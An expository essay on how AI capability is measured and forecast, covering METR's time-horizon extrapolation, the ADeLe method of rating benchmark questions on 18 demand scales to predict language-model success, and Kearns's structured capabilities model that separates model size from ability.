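Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all charts of this kind. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or stalling requires an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

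The flat stretch supports this objection, but many uses of the horizon remain valid. A manager who wants to hand half a day's programming to an AI needs to know its chance of success on tasks of that length, not whether the step from one hour to two is as big as the step from two to four. Similarly, geologists have long used the Mohs scale to rank minerals by which scratches which, though the step in hardness from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9.

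Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation predicted that AIs would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer pace of 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 167 in a little over seven months. Both calculations assume that the curve keeps roughly its present slope for tasks longer than those used to produce it. The horizon could jump after a modest improvement if week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AIs, or stall while AIs keep getting better if difficulty rises steeply in that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to rule out either possibility in advance.

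METR's record supports the argument from prediction. On self-contained software tasks, human time predicts what AIs can do, without anyone having to show that they program as people do. But people supplied only the units. The horizon and the slope came from AIs' own successes and failures, much as a licensing agency could fit a new line from driving programs' test scores to their crashes. The curve was fitted to today's AIs on METR's tasks, and those AIs resemble one another. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the average correlation between models' successes across tasks was about 0.73. An AI of a very different design might find other tasks hard, so its own results would be needed to check whether the same curve fits.

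## Predicting AI performance from rated task demands

METR describes each task by one number, the time it takes a person. But two tasks that each take an hour may require different abilities, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each task's demands on 18 separate scales. *Nature* published the final version of their method, called ADeLe, in 2026. One of the researchers, José Hernández-Orallo, had argued in 2012 that IQ tests don't suit machines.

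### Eighteen ratings for every question

Eleven of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two rate how unusual a question is and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

Each scale has a rubric that defines levels from 0 to 5+ and gives examples. These come from the rubric for mind modelling, which includes theory of mind:

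| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Solving a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Copying the buttons someone presses on a vending machine |
| 2 | Seeing that someone who hits a coconut with a rock wants the food inside |
| 3 | Seeing that someone who keeps checking their watch in a meeting probably wants to leave |
| 4 | Knowing that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, though Anne has moved it |
| 5+ | Leading a negotiation in which each party has different beliefs about the others' intentions |

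GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. In an example from the supplement to the *Nature* version of Zhou and colleagues' paper, it gave a question about a 58-year-old man a 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logic, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for mind modelling.

Some ratings are doubtful. Both GPT-4o and human raters gave a 5 for mind modelling to a question about a celebrity facing gossip. If she ignores the gossip, people will believe it, and if she denies it, it will spread further. Test-takers must choose what follows, and the best option is that she can't stop the gossip from damaging her reputation. The question already states how the public will react in each case, so simple logic seems to be enough to answer it. GPT-4o answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange, and suggest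 that either both raters were wrong or the scales missed something.

Fifteen language models then answered all the questions. To score a model's ability on one scale, the researchers used only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and calculated the share the model got right at each level. They fitted a falling curve to these shares, and the model's score was the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 in natural science. Adding more level-5 questions would lower its overall percentage of correct answers but not this score, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

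Some scores are above 5, the highest rating. These are less certain because they depend heavily on the assumption that every model would always fail at an imaginary level 20. That assumed point gets half the weight in the fit.

### How many people could answer?

To choose the scales, the researchers drew on theories of human abilities, such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll, and on studies of animals and AI. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they think reveal little about AI systems.

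The levels are also defined by how many people can answer correctly. A question is at level 4 if a random group of 10,000 people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, but a group of 1,000 wouldn't. (The paper defines the level as the highest one that meets the 95% condition, but this must be a mistake for the lowest, since bigger groups always have a better chance.) So between about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 people can answer a level 4 question correctly.

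The rubric for mind modelling doesn't fit this definition. It puts the story about Sally's marble at level 4, although young children can manage false-belief stories like it. The researchers got the idea for the definition from education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, without trying the questions on large groups of people. So a 4 in mind modelling may be far easier for people than a 4 in mathematics. A model's profile can't show whether the model is closer to human level in mind modelling or in mathematics, and there are no human profiles to compare it with.

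### Predicting single answers

The researchers then tried to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the 19 numbers for each question and the model's results. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One averaged the text's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small fine-tuned Llama model.

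Two measures show how well the predictor works. AUROC is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If the predictor predicts a 70% success rate for a group of questions and the model gets 66% right, the gap is 0.04.

| Questions from | Measure | Rated demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
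|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, though they gave more accurate probabilities. They helped more on tasks or benchmarks that the predictors hadn't seen. The comparison with embeddings is less impressive, because averaging a question's words discards their order.

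Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. This figure probably comes from the AUROC of the predictions for GPT-4o, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. The AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new ones and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

### Why a model can pass one reasoning test and fail another

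Some benchmarks demand abilities they weren't meant to test. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning, for example, also requires a good deal of most other abilities. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish moderate ability from high ability.

The ratings may also explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek got 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. GPT-4o rated most of the easy problems at about level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and more of the hard ones at level 4. The DeepSeek model's ability was close to these levels, so a small increase in demand caused a large drop in its score. By contrast, most questions in MATH500, which AI companies often cite as evidence of reasoning,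 were at levels 2 and 3.

A low score on a reasoning test can also have other causes. On RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, models did worse on proofs than on problems with numerical answers. The RIMO paper attributes this to weak mathematical reasoning, but writing a proof also requires more skill in expression, and the two parts used different grading methods.

These explanations are convincing only if GPT-4o can rate reasoning separately from how hard a question looks. On the hard part of OlymMATH, its ratings for critical thinking and related abilities rose too.

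### Useful ratings or real abilities?

Zhou and colleagues say that a model's ability profile can explain a failure by showing which ability was too low for the question. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, calls these abilities "general (universal)". The random forest's success isn't enough to show that models have them, because the forest never uses the ability scores. It learns which demand ratings go with right answers, and would predict just as well if the scales had no names.

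Another predictor does use the ability scores. For each scale, it calculates

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

The predictor gives a model with an ability of 4.3 a 79% chance of success at a demand of 3 and a 33% chance at a demand of 5. It then averages the chances across all the scales, giving extra weight to the lowest. Its AUROC was 0.76, clearly better than guessing but below the random forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks. The ability scores seem to come from the same answers the predictor was tested on, which would make prediction easier.

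The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this one rating gave an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.75 for all 19 numbers, so it achieved about four fifths of their improvement over guessing. The separate scales still gave better rankings and more accurate probabilities, but six of the numbers did almost as well as all 19, with an AUROC of 0.74.

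The profiles are better evidence that the abilities are real. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason before answering scored higher on logic and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect if the scales measured what their names suggest.

The reasoning models also did better on mind modelling, which surprised the researchers. The celebrity question suggests that better logic alone could have raised this score, because a question that demands equal amounts of logic and mind modelling counts towards both. The mind-modelling scale also had only about 300 questions.

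A stronger test would change one demand at a time. For example, researchers could rewrite a story so that the reader has to keep track of a character's beliefs, without making the logic harder. If the change mainly worsened the performance of models with low scores for mind modelling, that would be good evidence that those scores measure a separate ability.

### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models that answered them. Its ratings might therefore reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, and its answers were the easiest to predict. But when Zhou and colleagues used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead, the predictions were almost as good, and GPT-4o's answers were still the easiest to predict.

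Five of the researchers also checked 50 questions on each scale. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Some disagreements were large, though. For example, the researchers rated the demand for applied science 0 on a question about the results of fertilisation, while GPT-4o rated it 4. A check by outsiders would be more convincing, since the five raters helped develop the method and two language models may make the same mistakes.

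The method may also work less well for newer models. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which got 84% of the questions right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for o1 was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose adding some and using a second rubric for levels 5 to 10. This seems reasonable, but nobody can know how well it works until newer models have answered the harder questions. Each new model also has to answer thousands of questions before anyone can fit a predictor to its results.

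All the questions were in text and had one answer that a program could check, so the results don't show that the ratings can predict how a chatbot will handle a conversation with a patient. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, six of the 20 benchmarks came from one collection about time. A "new" benchmark from that collection may therefore have been similar to others the predictor had learned from. Zhou and colleagues expect predictions to improve as they add more varied benchmarks.

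Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. It does not retest the predictions.

### Starting from the scores

Zhou and colleagues chose the abilities before they looked at any model's answers. Other researchers infer abilities from how benchmark scores vary across models, as psychologists do with people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. One study of 29 models found three factors, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The other, of 591 models, found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the differences in scores.

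Kearns objects that such factors can largely reflect the size of the models, much as scores on the imaginary IntelliBench might reflect only the computing used in training. People have no comparable design feature that researchers can look up.

Scaling laws have the opposite weakness. They predict performance from a model's size or the computing used to train it, and a newer version first condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers for each model. But it makes no allowance for measurement error, so quirks of particular benchmarks can end up in what it calls capabilities. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

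| Approach | How it explains benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Factor model | Abilities, plus error |
| Scaling law | Size affects abilities, which determine scores |
| Structured capabilities model | Size affects abilities, which determine scores, plus error |

Kearns fitted the scaling law, the factor model and the combined model to results from a public leaderboard. The combined model fitted better than the factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on withheld benchmarks more accurately than the scaling law. Both results favour separating size from ability, but they concern whole benchmarks, not single questions.

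Abilities inferred in this way may change when new models are added to the leaderboard, whereas a model's ADeLe profile doesn't depend on other models. But ADeLe gives every model 18 scores even if some of the scales measure the same thing. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the scores vary independently among models of similar size, but they would need more than fifteen models from three families.
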